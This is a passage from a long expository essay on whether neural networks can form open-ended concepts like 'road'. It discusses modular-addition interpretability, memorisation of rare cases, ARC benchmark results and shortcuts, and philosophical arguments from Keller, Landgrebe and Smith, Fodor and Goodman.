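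cos(*ω*ₖ(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*ω*ₖ*a*) cos(*ω*ₖ*b*) − sin(*ω*ₖ*a*) sin(*ω*ₖ*b*)

sin(*ω*ₖ(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*ω*ₖ*a*) cos(*ω*ₖ*b*) + cos(*ω*ₖ*a*) sin(*ω*ₖ*b*)

A hand that passes the top of the clock simply carries on, so the subtraction of 113 happens automatically. In the last step, the network gave every possible answer *c* a score by adding several waves:

score(*c*) = Σₖ *α*ₖ cos(*ω*ₖ(*a* + *b* − *c*))

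The number *α*ₖ is the strength of each wave. At the right answer, *a* + *b* − *c* is zero or a multiple of 113, so every cosine equals 1 and all the waves peak together.

The network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The table shows why one frequency is not enough, using 70 + 60 as an example and giving all five waves equal strength.

| Possible answer | *k* = 14 | *k* = 35 | *k* = 41 | *k* = 42 | *k* = 52 | Total |
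|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 25 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

On frequency 14 alone, the wrong answer 25 scores 0.998 and almost ties with 17. The other waves separate them.

#### How the team found it

Nanda and colleagues first noticed that activity throughout the network rose and fell regularly as the input numbers changed. They applied a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies, and found that only a few frequencies mattered. This suggested that the network used the trigonometric method, but didn't prove it.

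They then checked whether the weights matched the formula. According to the formula, the last stage of the network should contain ten components, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. Those ten left a remainder of under 0.55% by size. Replacing the network's own scores with scores from the formula reduced its test error. Removing the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved it. The experiment therefore meets both of Freiesleben's conditions, since the relevant parts were active and the network's performance depended on them.

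The team also tracked how the method developed during training by measuring the error with only the five frequencies left in, and again with those five removed. The network first memorised the training pairs. The trigonometric method then grew gradually alongside the memorised answers, while accuracy on new pairs remained poor. That accuracy jumped later, when weight decay removed the memorised answers. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) attributes the delay to noise from the memorised answers, which interfered with the general method until they were removed. A test on new cases can therefore miss a rule that a network has already partly learned.

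Changing the training settings can lead networks to learn different mechanisms for the same task, according to earlier work described in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025). However, *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric identities in a network that received the numbers as images and generated an image of the answer.

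#### Why "road" is harder

Modular addition is close to an ideal category for a learner. The training set contained 30% of all possible pairs, and the team could test the system on all the others. No collection of street photographs covers a measurable share of the possible ones. Each sum also has exactly one right answer, whereas what counts as a road can depend on who is asking and what they are driving. The input contained only the two numbers, so there was no background feature, such as snow in a photograph, that the system could use as a shortcut.

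It also helped that people already knew the mathematics, so once Nanda and colleagues saw waves, they could write down a formula and compare the network with it. Nobody has a formula for "road" to look for inside a driving network. Nanda and colleagues' result refutes the general claim that a network trained on examples can only store them, but it doesn't show that any driving network has learned a rule as good as the one their network learned.

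### Why storing rare cases can help

In the addition task, storing pairs only hindered the learner because all the pairs follow one rule. In data with many rare exceptions, a learner may do better by storing some of them.

The computer scientist Vitaly Feldman made this argument in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019). He counts the label of an example as memorised if a model trained with the example gets it right but a model trained without it probably would not. As a formula:

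memorisation of *x* = P(right about *x*, trained with *x*) − P(right about *x*, trained without *x*)

A value near 1 means that the other examples did not help. Feldman argued that the main obstacle to accuracy in many datasets is a shortage of data on rare cases (the long tail), rather than label errors. A model may therefore have to memorise labels that look useless to get close to the best possible accuracy.

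Suppose that a collection of 10,000 street images includes 1,000 rare kinds of scene, each appearing once, and that each kind will make up about one in 10,000 future scenes. One of these images shows a street covered in fallen blossom, and no other image gives evidence that a road can be pink. Ignoring that image would cause errors in at most about one in 10,000 future scenes. But a learner that ignores all 1,000 single examples could get up to 10% of future scenes wrong.

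A stored picture of a street with blossom on it helps with the next such street only if the network treats the two as similar, since they won't match pixel for pixel. That depends on the network's representation, the list of numbers it turns an image into before deciding. What the network has learned from other images therefore determines how far the stored exception extends. So a driving network could memorise thousands of odd scenes and still have a general concept of road, rather than just a list of cases.

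Feldman's view has some experimental support. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, reports that later experiments on image classification supported it, but that it is unclear how well the theoretical results apply to typical datasets. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) reports the first test of it on language tasks and also describes memorisation as useful where the data have a long tail.

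Memorising also has a drawback. *SoK* (2023), a survey of the subject, points out that a learner cannot statistically distinguish useful rare examples from mislabelled ones during training. If an annotator had carelessly outlined a flower bed as road, that picture would look just as informative as the street with the blossom, and a network that memorised one would tend to memorise the other.

### Mitchell's doubts and the ARC puzzles

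Melanie Mitchell, who studies abstraction at the Santa Fe Institute, has a more demanding idea of what a concept is. In a 2023 interview with Communications of the ACM, she said that neural networks can tell whether a picture contains a dog, a cat or a car but "do not have a rich understanding of any of those categories". People, she said, can extend a concept such as "bridge" and immediately understand a bridge between two people or bridging the gender gap. The article concluded that getting AI to form concepts was still a fundamentally unsolved problem.

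A network could fall short of Mitchell's standard and still have a concept of road that is usable for driving, since a car doesn't need to understand "the road to recovery". Her other criticism is more relevant to driving. She had found that some networks used shortcuts to beat the average person on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test in which people complete a visual pattern.

Mitchell preferred the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet created in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and apply it to a new grid. In early 2023 the best program solved 20% of the puzzles, mostly by brute-force search. Some people told Mitchell that GPT-type models would solve the puzzles very soon, and she replied, "I am pretty convinced that they will not."

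Mitchell was wrong about the scores. After the 2024 competition, a preview version of OpenAI's o3 model reached 76% at low effort and 88% at high effort, according to *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025). The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reports in *Claude Opus 5* (2026) that the model scored 97.5% on the original type of puzzle, now called ARC-AGI-1. The newest version, ARC-AGI-3, uses interactive environments, and the foundation put the best score at about 0.5% when it released the test in March 2026. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used features designed by OpenAI, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Few people in 2023 would have read Mitchell's prediction narrowly enough to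 exclude models that, like o3, reason at length before answering.

High scores may still come from shortcuts. Mitchell's group already had a benchmark suited to checking for them. In *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023) grouped simpler puzzles of the same type around 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". People did much better than the machines of the time. In *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks*, Mitchell (2023) reported that GPT-4 also fell well short of people and that its multimodal version did even worse.

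#### Correct answers from unintended rules

By 2025 o3 could match people on ConceptARC, solving 77% of the 480 test cases at medium effort when the grids were written as digits, against 73% for people. Beger and colleagues therefore asked models for the rule as well as the answer. They sorted the rules by hand into those that captured the intended idea, those that fitted the examples in some other way, and those that were wrong.

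In one puzzle, the solver had to remove the top and bottom objects. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the objects by size, breaking ties by the number that stood for each colour, and removing the first two. This rule fitted every example the model received. But the colour numbers were arbitrary, and the rule gave the wrong answer on the test grid.

Of o3's correct answers, about 27% came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% for people. The gap is probably real, but its size is uncertain, partly because the team could not classify about 19% of the human rules for correct answers. People also saw coloured pictures rather than digits, and Beger and colleagues acknowledge that people might use similar shortcuts if they worked from digits. Most of o3's correct answers came with the intended rule, which is hard to reconcile with the view that AI can't form such concepts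 at all.

A simpler experiment gives firmer evidence of a shortcut. The team replaced each digit with a symbol such as "?" or "&", leaving the puzzles otherwise unchanged. On ARC-AGI-1, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 fell from 77% to 63% in one run and from 81% to 67% in another. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, it fell from about 23% to between 13% and 17%. The model had apparently come to depend partly on the usual digits, though it still solved most of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles without them.

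When the tasks were shown as pictures instead of digits, accuracy understated o3's grasp of the rules rather than overstating it. At medium effort and with programming tools, o3 got only 29% of the answers right but stated the intended rule in 40% of cases. It often recognised the rule but then failed to draw the correct grid. Accuracy alone can therefore hide a concept the model has recognised or a shortcut it has used. This matters for driving, where the input is also visual and comes from cameras.

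#### Whether a rule survives repeated use

Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, tested newer models on five other uses of each rule. A model had to write the rule as a program, judge whether five grid pairs followed it, invent an example, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from an output grid to an input. The five models scored between 63% and 89% on the ordinary ARC-AGI-1 task. They passed all five additional tests only 21% to 58% of the time, and 1% to 8% of the time on 50 new puzzles.

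These figures look worse than they are, partly because someone who passed each test 90% of the time, independently, would pass all five only 59% of the time. The team also ran the models mostly at low effort and did not measure how many people would pass everything. When a model had written a correct program but got another test wrong, its wrong answer agreed with its program in only 21% of cases on ARC-AGI-1. Low agreement is almost inevitable when the program is right and the answer is wrong, and each test ran in a fresh session, so the model couldn't consult its earlier program. Still, the result shows that a model can write the right rule on one occasion and break it on another.

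Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, looked for the same inconsistency by giving models ten test grids for each of 1,600 new puzzles. The best openly available model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the grids right. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%. If it had either fully grasped or completely missed each rule, both figures would be about 63%. If it had instead had an independent 63% chance on each grid, it would have solved all ten in about 1% of the puzzles. The model seems to have learned many of the rules well enough to use them often but not reliably.

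At the layer where the pattern was clearest, the team also found that in 73% of comparisons the model represented two puzzles that required the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, more similarly than two that required different operations. Chance would give 50%. For the 16 ConceptARC concepts, the figure was about 65%. This is weaker evidence than Nanda and colleagues had for modular addition, because nobody has yet altered these representations to test whether the model uses them.

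Mondorf and colleagues also trained a much smaller network from scratch, with three examples of each puzzle. It solved all ten test grids in 2% of the puzzles. They suspected that three examples had left it with partial rules or shortcuts, so they gave it 24, and it then solved all ten in 58%, more than any of the large models. Mitchell would not count this as humanlike abstraction, since she considers learning from a few examples to be its essence. A company that trains a car on millions of images can use a less strict standard.

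## The argument that a finite system cannot define an open-ended concept

Nanda and colleagues' network learned a rule for all 12,769 sums on its clock, but 12,769 is a finite number. The supply of possible roads has no such limit, and every network does. In its simplest form, the argument that a network therefore cannot have the concept runs as follows:

1. The category "road" has unlimited members.
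2. A finite system holds only finitely many cases.
3. To have the concept of a category is to specify its members.
4. Therefore no finite system has the concept "road".

The premise about storage is true, and the estimate of 3.6 bits per weight even puts a rough number on it. The premise that fails is the third, because a short rule can specify the members of a category without listing them, as it did for the even numbers. Here is another such rule:

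*r* = the remainder after dividing *n* by 7

*n* belongs to the category if *r* = 3, and otherwise it does not

The rule includes 10, 59 and 700,003, excludes 700,004, and classifies every other whole number too. Applying it takes a fixed amount of memory, however long the number is, because a machine can read the digits from left to right and keep only a running remainder, *r*. For each new digit *d*, it replaces *r* with the remainder after dividing 10*r* + *d* by 7. With 59, *r* is 5 after the first digit. The second digit gives 10 × 5 + 9 = 59, which leaves a remainder of 3, so 59 belongs. The running remainder has only seven possible values, so a machine with seven internal states can sort whole numbers of any length.

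A defender can answer that roads are not numbers and that nobody created the category by writing down a rule. That is fair, but it changes the argument. The third premise now has to be that having a concept requires a rule that gives the right answer in every case, and the argument needs a further premise, that no finite rule does this for "road". Critics of AI have offered support for something like this further premise from the theory of computation, from the complexity of the world and from the open texture of words. (Whether a finite set of examples can lead a learner to the right rule is a separate problem.)

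### Keller's blind spots

Andreas Keller, who has a background in computer science and writes about the limits of formal systems, argues that every learning algorithm has "systematic blind spots". He gives the proof in *Artificial, But Not Intelligent*, an essay on the website Against Professional Philosophy. He gives it again in part five of his series *Creativistic Philosophy* (2025), using yes-or-no properties of whole numbers.

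Suppose that a program produces a list of such properties, *A*₁, *A*₂, *A*₃ and so on. The list might begin like this:

| *n* | *A*₁: odd | *A*₂: even | *A*₃: 3 or less | *A*₄: divisible by 3 | New property *N* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **yes** | no | yes | no | no |
| 2 | no | **yes** | yes | no | no |
| 3 | yes | no | **yes** | yes | no |
| 4 | no | yes | no | **no** | yes |

The new property reverses the answers on the diagonal, which are in bold:

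*N*(*n*) = not *A*ₙ(*n*)

*N* differs from "odd" on the number 1, from "even" on the number 2, and from the *n*th property on the number *n*. It is therefore not on the list, but a program can compute it by running the original program and reversing one answer. If we add *N* to the list, the same construction produces another property that is missing. So no single program can list all the properties that programs can compute.

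Keller applies this to machine learning. A learning algorithm turns a set of training data into a program. Since one can code any such set as a whole number, the algorithm in effect lists every program it could produce, one for dataset 1, one for dataset 2 and so on. If those programs always give an answer, as an ordinary neural network does, the diagonal construction yields a property that the algorithm cannot learn from any dataset.

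The mathematics is standard, and the conclusion about learning algorithms follows, but it does not show that a learned system cannot grasp "road". No single algorithm covers every computable property, though one can write an algorithm for each of them, as Keller notes in the sixth part of the series. Applying the theorem to a driving system would require showing that its learning algorithm misses "road", and Keller does not try to show this for any everyday category. The missing property in his proof is a peculiar one that he builds from the learning algorithm itself, and a different algorithm could include it. He also expects learning algorithms to do very well on large sets of problems that contain some regularity, which roads surely do.

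The theorem also requires infinitely many possible inputs, and a camera can produce only finitely many different images. A colour image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, with 256 levels for each of three colours, can take 256^3,000,000 forms, a number with about 7.2 million digits. Any way of sorting finitely many images is computable, though it might take an absurdly large table. The same is true of video of any fixed length. So uncomputability isn't what makes "road" hard for a system with cameras.

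Networks do have a more ordinary limitation, because their size restricts which categories they can learn. At 32 bits each, the 250,000 or so weights of NVIDIA's steering network could take at most 2^8,000,000 different settings. The number of ways to sort all those images into roads and non-roads is 2 raised to a power that itself has 7.2 million digits, so a network of that size could learn almost none of them. But almost all of them look like random labels, and no person could learn them either. Counting doesn't show whether a network can learn the sorting that people use, which is what matters for driving.

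Keller also makes an argument that bears on Daylight's wish for a compressed model of the world. The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. No program can compute this length in every case, so no method of compression always finds the shortest description. Keller regards learning as a kind of compression and concludes that it has the same limit. The result is again correct but too weak, because a car's rule only has to be short enough to fit in its computer and accurate enough to drive by, even if a shorter rule exists.

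### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

The AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith think the obstacle is the complexity of brains and their surroundings. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), they argue that artificial general intelligence, meaning a machine at least as intelligent as a human, is impossible. They say the only way to engineer one is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software, which would take a mathematical model that predicts how the system behaves. In their view, nobody can build such a model of a complex system such as the brain, and they compare the hope of building a general intelligence to that of building a perpetual motion machine.

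They use "complex" in a demanding sense. The philosopher Jonathan Simon lists their seven criteria in his *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)* (2023):

- The parts of the system, and the ways they interact, change over time.
- Different kinds of parts interact in different ways.
- Several of the basic physical forces act at once.
- Averaging over the system's possible states doesn't predict its path.
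- A supply of energy keeps it from settling down.
- Its boundary with its surroundings shifts.
- Small differences at the start can lead to large differences later.

Landgrebe and Smith accept that AI has had great success with narrow tasks such as image recognition, so a network that labels road pixels is not a counterexample to their argument. Their argument is aimed more at tasks like driving among people in changing weather. Discussing self-driving cars, they ask for "the sort of reliability that can be provided by mathematical proof" and say that no one can attain it where complex systems are involved. They also claim that no distribution exists from which one could draw adequate training material for conversation. If the same were true of traffic, no collection of driving data would stay representative for long.

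Simon replies that people cope with hurricanes partly by using computer models, which are flawed but arguably the best tools available. If that counts as coping, then a machine can cope with a flawed model too. If it doesn't, then people can't cope with hurricanes either, and the argument gives no example of something only people can do. Simon grants that good approximations get harder to find as a system becomes more chaotic and its statistics shift, but he doubts that finding them is impossible in principle. He cites NASA's DART and OSIRIS-REx missions, which reached their asteroids, as examples of what people can do when they have the will.

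It matters a great deal how long an approximation has to hold. In a chaotic system, a small initial error *e*₀ grows at first roughly as

*e*(*t*) = *e*₀ · 2^(*t*/*T*)

where *T* is the time the error takes to double. Suppose, purely for illustration, that errors in predicting the traffic double every second. A prediction for ten seconds ahead then has 1,024 times the initial error and is probably useless. But a car that takes new measurements ten times a second can correct itself each time, and in a tenth of a second the error grows by only about 7%. The car does have to look further ahead than that to brake in time. Stopping from 72 km/h on dry asphalt takes about three seconds, in which the error would grow eightfold. That is a serious engineering problem, but it is much easier than predicting whether it will rain next Saturday, and the road itself mostly stays where it is.

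William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at Smith's university, objects to the word "impossible". In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023), he contrasts the book with the proof that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. That proof derives a contradiction from the assumption that such a program exists. He argues that Landgrebe and Smith show at most that nobody can model complex systems with the mathematics now available. They themselves say that complex systems do not meet the conditions for any *known* type of model. He compares their case to arguing that nobody can reach the moon because no ladder is long enough.

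Rapaport also doubts that a better model would always be a more complete one. Every model leaves things out, and a person or machine that tried to consider everything would be unable to act. A hot-air balloonist does better to ignore the individual atoms of the gas. Rapaport does not see why a self-driving car should have to meet the standard of mathematical proof when human drivers don't. He would compare the total number of serious accidents, while accepting that self-driving cars might have some kinds of accidents that people do not.

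Landgrebe and Smith have answered both critics. They deny that they demanded a perfect emulation. They argue that because mathematics can describe only regularities and complex systems behave irregularly, nobody can model even a parrot's ability to master, without trial and error, a new situation it meets while looking for food. They agree that the argument about coping is flawed but say it is Simon's, not theirs. They also insist that a program is not a complex system just because its output resembles that of one.

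This last point may matter to someone who wants to know whether a machine has a mind, but it matters much less to a passenger, who needs the output to be right. The parrot is a better challenge, because a system that could never act sensibly outside its past data would be a poor driver, and people can test whether this is so. The demand for proof is harder to defend, partly because Landgrebe and Smith also say in their answer that there is no mathematical model of how friction slows a tyre, and that a machine's tests need not be mathematical. Engineers measure the grip of tyres, and the public relies on brakes every day because of those measurements, so it is unclear why the software should need a proof when the brakes do not.

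### Undecided cases and fixed weights

A rule could work for every ordinary road and still not settle an unforeseen case. If the established use of "road" doesn't determine whether a flying corridor is a road, more evidence about that use won't either. People deal with such cases by extending or changing the concept. According to the argument from open texture, a trained network can't do this because its weights no longer change.

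The network will still output a label, *f*(*x*; *w*), for any image *x*, where *w* stands for all its weights. But the weights were set before anyone raised the question, so the label shows only what the arithmetic happens to produce.

Peter Voss and Mlađan Jovanović make a similar objection from engineering, without discussing open texture. In *Concepts is All You Need* (2023), they argue that a system with human-level intelligence must form and revise concepts while in use. They object that the vectors in large language models, the lists of numbers that represent words and ideas, are set during training and do not change when people use the model. They also object that these vectors reflect what helps predict the training data, not the features of real things, and that every vector has the same length whether the concept is simple or complicated.

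Voss's company, Aigo, builds a rival system that stores what it learns in a network of linked facts and can change them immediately. In August 2023, Voss and Jovanović gave three systems 419 simple statements, some of which corrected others. For example, they stated that Tina wants a dog and a cat, and then that she only wants a cat. They then asked 737 questions. Aigo's system answered 89% correctly, Anthropic's Claude 2 answered 35%, and GPT-4 scored below 1%. Voss and Jovanović describe GPT-4 as unable to perform the test. The results are weak evidence for their view, since Aigo's developers designed and scored the test themselves and both competing models are long out of date. Also, learning that Tina no longer wants a dog changes a belief about Tina, not the concept "dog".

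One reply to the argument is that engineers can retrain the network, which replaces the weights *w* with new values and can move the network's boundary for a category. Landgrebe and Smith treat change over time as a mark of complex systems, and Simon similarly replies that a network's parameters do evolve during training and that the data it samples can also change. For instance, when Varma and colleagues trained the same design on Indian images, it drew the edge of the road differently from the network trained on German images.

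A critic can object that the engineers, rather than the system, then settle the new case. Keller describes algorithms, including all current AI models, as "finite and fixed" packages of knowledge that cannot modify themselves. But individual drivers don't usually settle such cases either. After the House of Lords held that car parks were not roads, the government brought in a second category, and motorists had to accept it. Nobody would say that motorists had lacked the concept of a road until then. In his earlier essay, Keller also concedes that one can regard a conventional AI, together with a team of programmers who monitor and modify it, as a generally intelligent entity. A robotaxi company that retrains its network after each surprise seems to fit that description.

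But retraining takes too long to help a car that has just reached a flooded lane at night. A network with fixed weights can also adapt to its context. If it receives further information *c* along with the image *x*, its output is *f*(*x*, *c*; *w*), and a change in *c* can change the output without any change in the weights *w*. The information might be a message that a ramp has closed, or a recording of what happened to the car in front.

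Simon points out that language models handle context this way through attention, which lets each part of the input affect how the network processes the others. Voss and Jovanović's complaint is therefore only partly right. The stored weights stay the same during use, but the vectors a transformer computes for a word depend on the surrounding text. A model that solves an ARC puzzle has also adapted this way, usually without changing its weights. This adaptation is temporary, so it cannot fully replace learning.

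Neither reply eliminates open texture. If nothing yet determines whether the flying corridor is a road, no computer or brain can discover the answer, so someone has to decide. The car then needs a way to receive that decision, either through new weights or through its context.

### Whether brains escape the argument

The human brain is finite too, and people have the concept "road", so finiteness alone can't prevent a system from having an open-ended concept. This defeats the simplest version of the argument, unless its defenders are willing to say that people also lack the concept. In that case people drive well without it, and cars presumably could too. Critics of AI have therefore looked for another difference between brains and networks.

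Keller answers that people are not algorithms, because they do mathematics and write programs, and no general algorithm exists for either. He concludes that people are "protean", meaning that no single formal theory could cover everything they might come to do. This inference is doubtful, because although no algorithm solves every mathematical problem, mathematicians don't either, and an algorithm can solve many. Keller himself holds that anything that goes beyond algorithms will make mistakes. If mistakes are allowed, people can succeed often without doing anything an algorithm couldn't, so their success is not evidence that they go beyond algorithms. He also thinks that engineers could build protean machines, possibly quite easily, so even on his view the limit applies to present designs and not to everything artificial.

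Landgrebe and Smith say that the brain, unlike a computer, is a complex system that evolved to cope with other complex systems. They do not claim that the brain breaks any law of physics. Rapaport responds that people manage with incomplete knowledge of the world, and asks why a machine could not do the same, unless people have some mysterious ability of their own. Landgrebe and Smith can reply that nobody understands how people do this, and that engineers cannot build what they cannot model. NVIDIA's steering network weakens that reply, because it showed that engineers can build a machine that recognises a road without first writing down how people do it.

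Voss and Jovanović identify a more practical difference, which is that people keep learning throughout their lives. This difference is real and may well explain why a visitor to an unfamiliar country adjusts faster than a network does. But it is a difference in design, not size. Engineers could let a network keep adjusting its weights in use, although a company might not want a fleet of cars that behave differently from the ones it tested.

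### Fodor's case against learning concepts

From 1975 onwards, the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that no one can learn a fundamentally new concept. His doubt applies to both brains and networks. Joshua Rule and Steven Piantadosi, psychologists at Berkeley, reconstruct and reject his reasoning in *The End of Radical Concept Nativism* (2025).

Fodor assumed that learning a concept means forming a hypothesis and testing it. In a typical experiment, people look at various shapes and have to work out which are "daxes". Someone who tests the hypothesis that daxes are things that are small or red must already be able to think "small or red". The evidence can change how confident the person is in the hypothesis, but it can't supply the idea. Fodor also thought that very few everyday concepts have definitions that would let people build them from simpler ones. He therefore concluded that nearly all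 the concepts people express in single words are innate, including, notoriously, "carburetor". By 2008 he was arguing that people cannot learn even concepts built from simpler ones.

The puzzle also applies to machines. As Rule and Piantadosi note, a neural network's design determines in advance all the values its weights could take. Training only selects one combination of them. In Fodor's terms, a way of following roads was among the 2^8,000,000 possible settings of NVIDIA's network from the start, so the engineers did not supply it.

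Alan Turing considered much the same puzzle in 1950. A machine's rules of operation should describe what it will do whatever happens to it, so it may seem to have nothing left to learn. Turing answered that the rules which change in learning are "of a rather less pretentious kind" and are valid only temporarily. In a neural network, for example, learning changes the weights but not the procedure for correcting them.

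Rule and Piantadosi build on this, starting from the fact that some very simple systems can carry out every possible computation. One of them, Rule 110, is a row of black and white cells. Each cell's next colour depends on its current colour and those of its two neighbours, with eight short instructions, one for each combination. If concepts are computations, then some pattern of black and white cells could express "carburetor", so the concept has parts that are not themselves concepts, just as a letter on a computer consists of bits that are not letters. Such a system could also express any concept in principle, so learning a new concept can't mean gaining the ability in principle to express it. Fodor's argument that learning never provides this ability therefore loses its force.

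Because real learners have limited memory, learning can extend what they are able to think. A mind that can combine at most five symbols at a time cannot directly form a concept that takes six. But it can combine three of the symbols into a named chunk, do the same with the other three, and then form the concept from the two new symbols. A learner driver might combine "flat", "firm" and "clear" into "passable", and "connected", "wide enough" and "permitted" into "open to me", and then think of ground that is both. Fodor accepted that such practical limits exist but considered them theoretically uninteresting. Rule and Piantadosi reply that every actual human mind has them.

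They also reject the idea that one either has a concept or lacks it. For a concept *c*, they propose the measure

degree of possession = *T*(*c*) − *R*(*c*)

*T*(*c*) is the total information needed to specify the concept, and *R*(*c*) is the part the learner still has to get from its surroundings. Rule and Piantadosi illustrate this with word processors and the text of *The Hobbit*, which contains about 587,000 bits of information. A program with only a keyboard can display the book if someone types it in, but nearly all the information comes from the typist. A program with a single button that prints the whole text possesses practically all of it. If the program has an unlabelled button for each of the 19 chapters, the user has to supply the order, which takes log₂ 19! ≈ 57 bits. With a button for each of about 4,850 sentences, the order takes log₂ 4,850! ≈ 52,400 bits, so the program possesses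 about 91% of the text. (Rule and Piantadosi give 36,316 bits and 94%, apparently because they used natural logarithms for this case.) All four programs could in principle display the same texts.

Nobody knows how much information it takes to specify "road", so we can't calculate the measure for a driving system. It still suggests comparing systems by how much more evidence each needs before it can handle an unfamiliar kind of road. On that basis, Daylight's young driver, who can manage in both Mumbai and New York, has more of the concept than the network trained only on German streets.

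Rule and Piantadosi assume that the mind is a computation, which Keller, Landgrebe and Smith all deny, so their answer to Fodor is open to dispute when applied to people. It is on firmer ground when applied to a neural network, which is a computation whether or not the mind is. Before training, the steering network could have followed roads in the same sense that a word processor with only a keyboard could have displayed *The Hobbit*, since each lacked only the right input. The network got that input from 72 hours of people's driving.

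## What a finite set of examples can settle

NVIDIA's 72 hours of recordings showed how people had steered on certain roads, but not which other places are similar enough for a car to do the same there. Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an industrial engineer, raised this problem in 1988 in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*. They wrote that everyone who builds neural networks agrees that a network must generalise. After enough examples pairing certain inputs with an output, it should give the same output for further inputs of the same type. But they asked, "What counts as the same type?"

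If a network's answers don't fit the definition its designer has in mind, the designer concludes that it has failed to generalise. Dreyfus and Dreyfus thought one could equally well conclude that the network had been following a different definition. When the network trained on German streets marked flat Indian roadsides as road, it can be described as either misapplying the annotators' category or correctly applying another one, such as "flat ground between the buildings".

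Intelligence tests also use examples that fit more than one rule. The sequence 2, 4, 8 can continue with 16, if each number is double the last, or with 14, if the amount added grows by 2 each time. The question has an agreed answer only because most people share a sense of which rule is simple and reasonable.

According to Dreyfus and Dreyfus, designers get around the problem by deciding in advance which generalisations to allow and building the network so that it can produce no others. After enough examples, only the generalisation the designer wanted still fits. Dreyfus and Dreyfus accepted this for toy problems. In real situations, they argued, much of human intelligence consists in generalising in ways that suit the context, and a network limited to its designer's generalisations can't adapt to a new context. They held that to share people's sense of what is appropriate, a network would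 have to share their needs, desires and emotions, and have a humanlike body that can get hurt.

This argument combines a logical point, that examples alone never determine how to apply a category to new cases, with a claim that people's bodies provide what the examples leave out. One can accept the logical point and still doubt the claim about bodies.

### Roads and "snoads"

The philosopher Nelson Goodman made the logical point in 1954 with an invented word, "grue". Something is grue if it is green and examined before a certain future date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. But if all emeralds are grue, those first examined after that date will be blue. The emeralds examined so far support that prediction as well as they support the prediction that later ones will be green.

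We can construct a similar word for the Cityscapes photographs, because Cordts and colleagues avoided snow. Let a "snoad" be a road without snow on it or a pavement with snow on it. If no photograph shows a snow-covered street, the snoads in the 2,975 training images are exactly the roads. A network that had learned "snoad" would make no mistakes on the training or test images, but in snow it would send a car along the pavement. One snowy photograph would rule out "snoad", but not a similar word based on fallen blossom or any other condition missing from the collection.

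The definition of "snoad" mentions snow only because we start with the words "road" and "pavement", so the mention of snow is not a good reason to dismiss the word. Goodman answered this kind of objection in the same way. Let a "snavement" be a pavement without snow or a road with snow. People who had grown up with "snoad" and "snavement" would have to define "road" as a snoad without snow or a snavement with snow, and our word would seem contrived to them.

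*The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) treats Goodman's riddle as a problem about what induction is, which remains even if we know that induction is justified, because we still might not know which past patterns to extend. Goodman's answer was that some words are "projectable", largely because people have a long record of using them to make predictions. This gives people a reason to prefer "road" to "snoad", but a new network has no such record.

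In practice, the concern is that a network will learn a more natural alternative than "snoad". Achille and Soatto (2022), in *On the Learnability of Physical Concepts*, point out that a set of photographs labelled "kitchen" may also fit "indoors", "furniture" or "white stuff". To exclude these, the photographs have to vary in everything irrelevant to being a kitchen, such as lighting, materials and viewpoint, and should include some outdoor kitchens.

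### No free lunch

David Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, turned the logical point into a theorem about learning methods. Loosely speaking, for any two methods, each makes fewer errors than the other on cases outside the training data for the same number of target rules. Researchers call results of this kind "no free lunch" theorems.

The theorem applies even to methods that look absurd. In cross-validation, engineers hold back part of the training data and choose the method that makes the fewest errors on that part. Wolpert compared this with "anti-cross-validation", which chooses the method that makes the most errors. Neither has an advantage when results are averaged over all possible target rules.

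Sterkenburg and Grünwald illustrate the theorem with bowls of oatmeal, but roads work just as well. Suppose ground has three yes-or-no properties: paved, level and dry. There are eight kinds of ground, and 2⁸ = 256 possible rules for sorting them into roads and non-roads. A learner receives the right answers for six kinds, but not for a level, dry dirt track or a level, flooded street. Four of the 256 rules fit those answers. The table compares a learner that, of the two missing kinds, accepts only the dirt track with one that accepts only the flooded street.

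| Rule that is actually correct | Correct answers if the learner accepts only the track | Correct answers if the learner accepts only the flooded street |
|---|---|---|
| Both are roads | 1 | 1 |
| Only the dirt track is a road | 2 | 0 |
| Only the flooded street is a road | 0 | 2 |
| Neither is a road | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 1 |

Any other learner would also average one right answer out of two, which is no better than tossing a coin.

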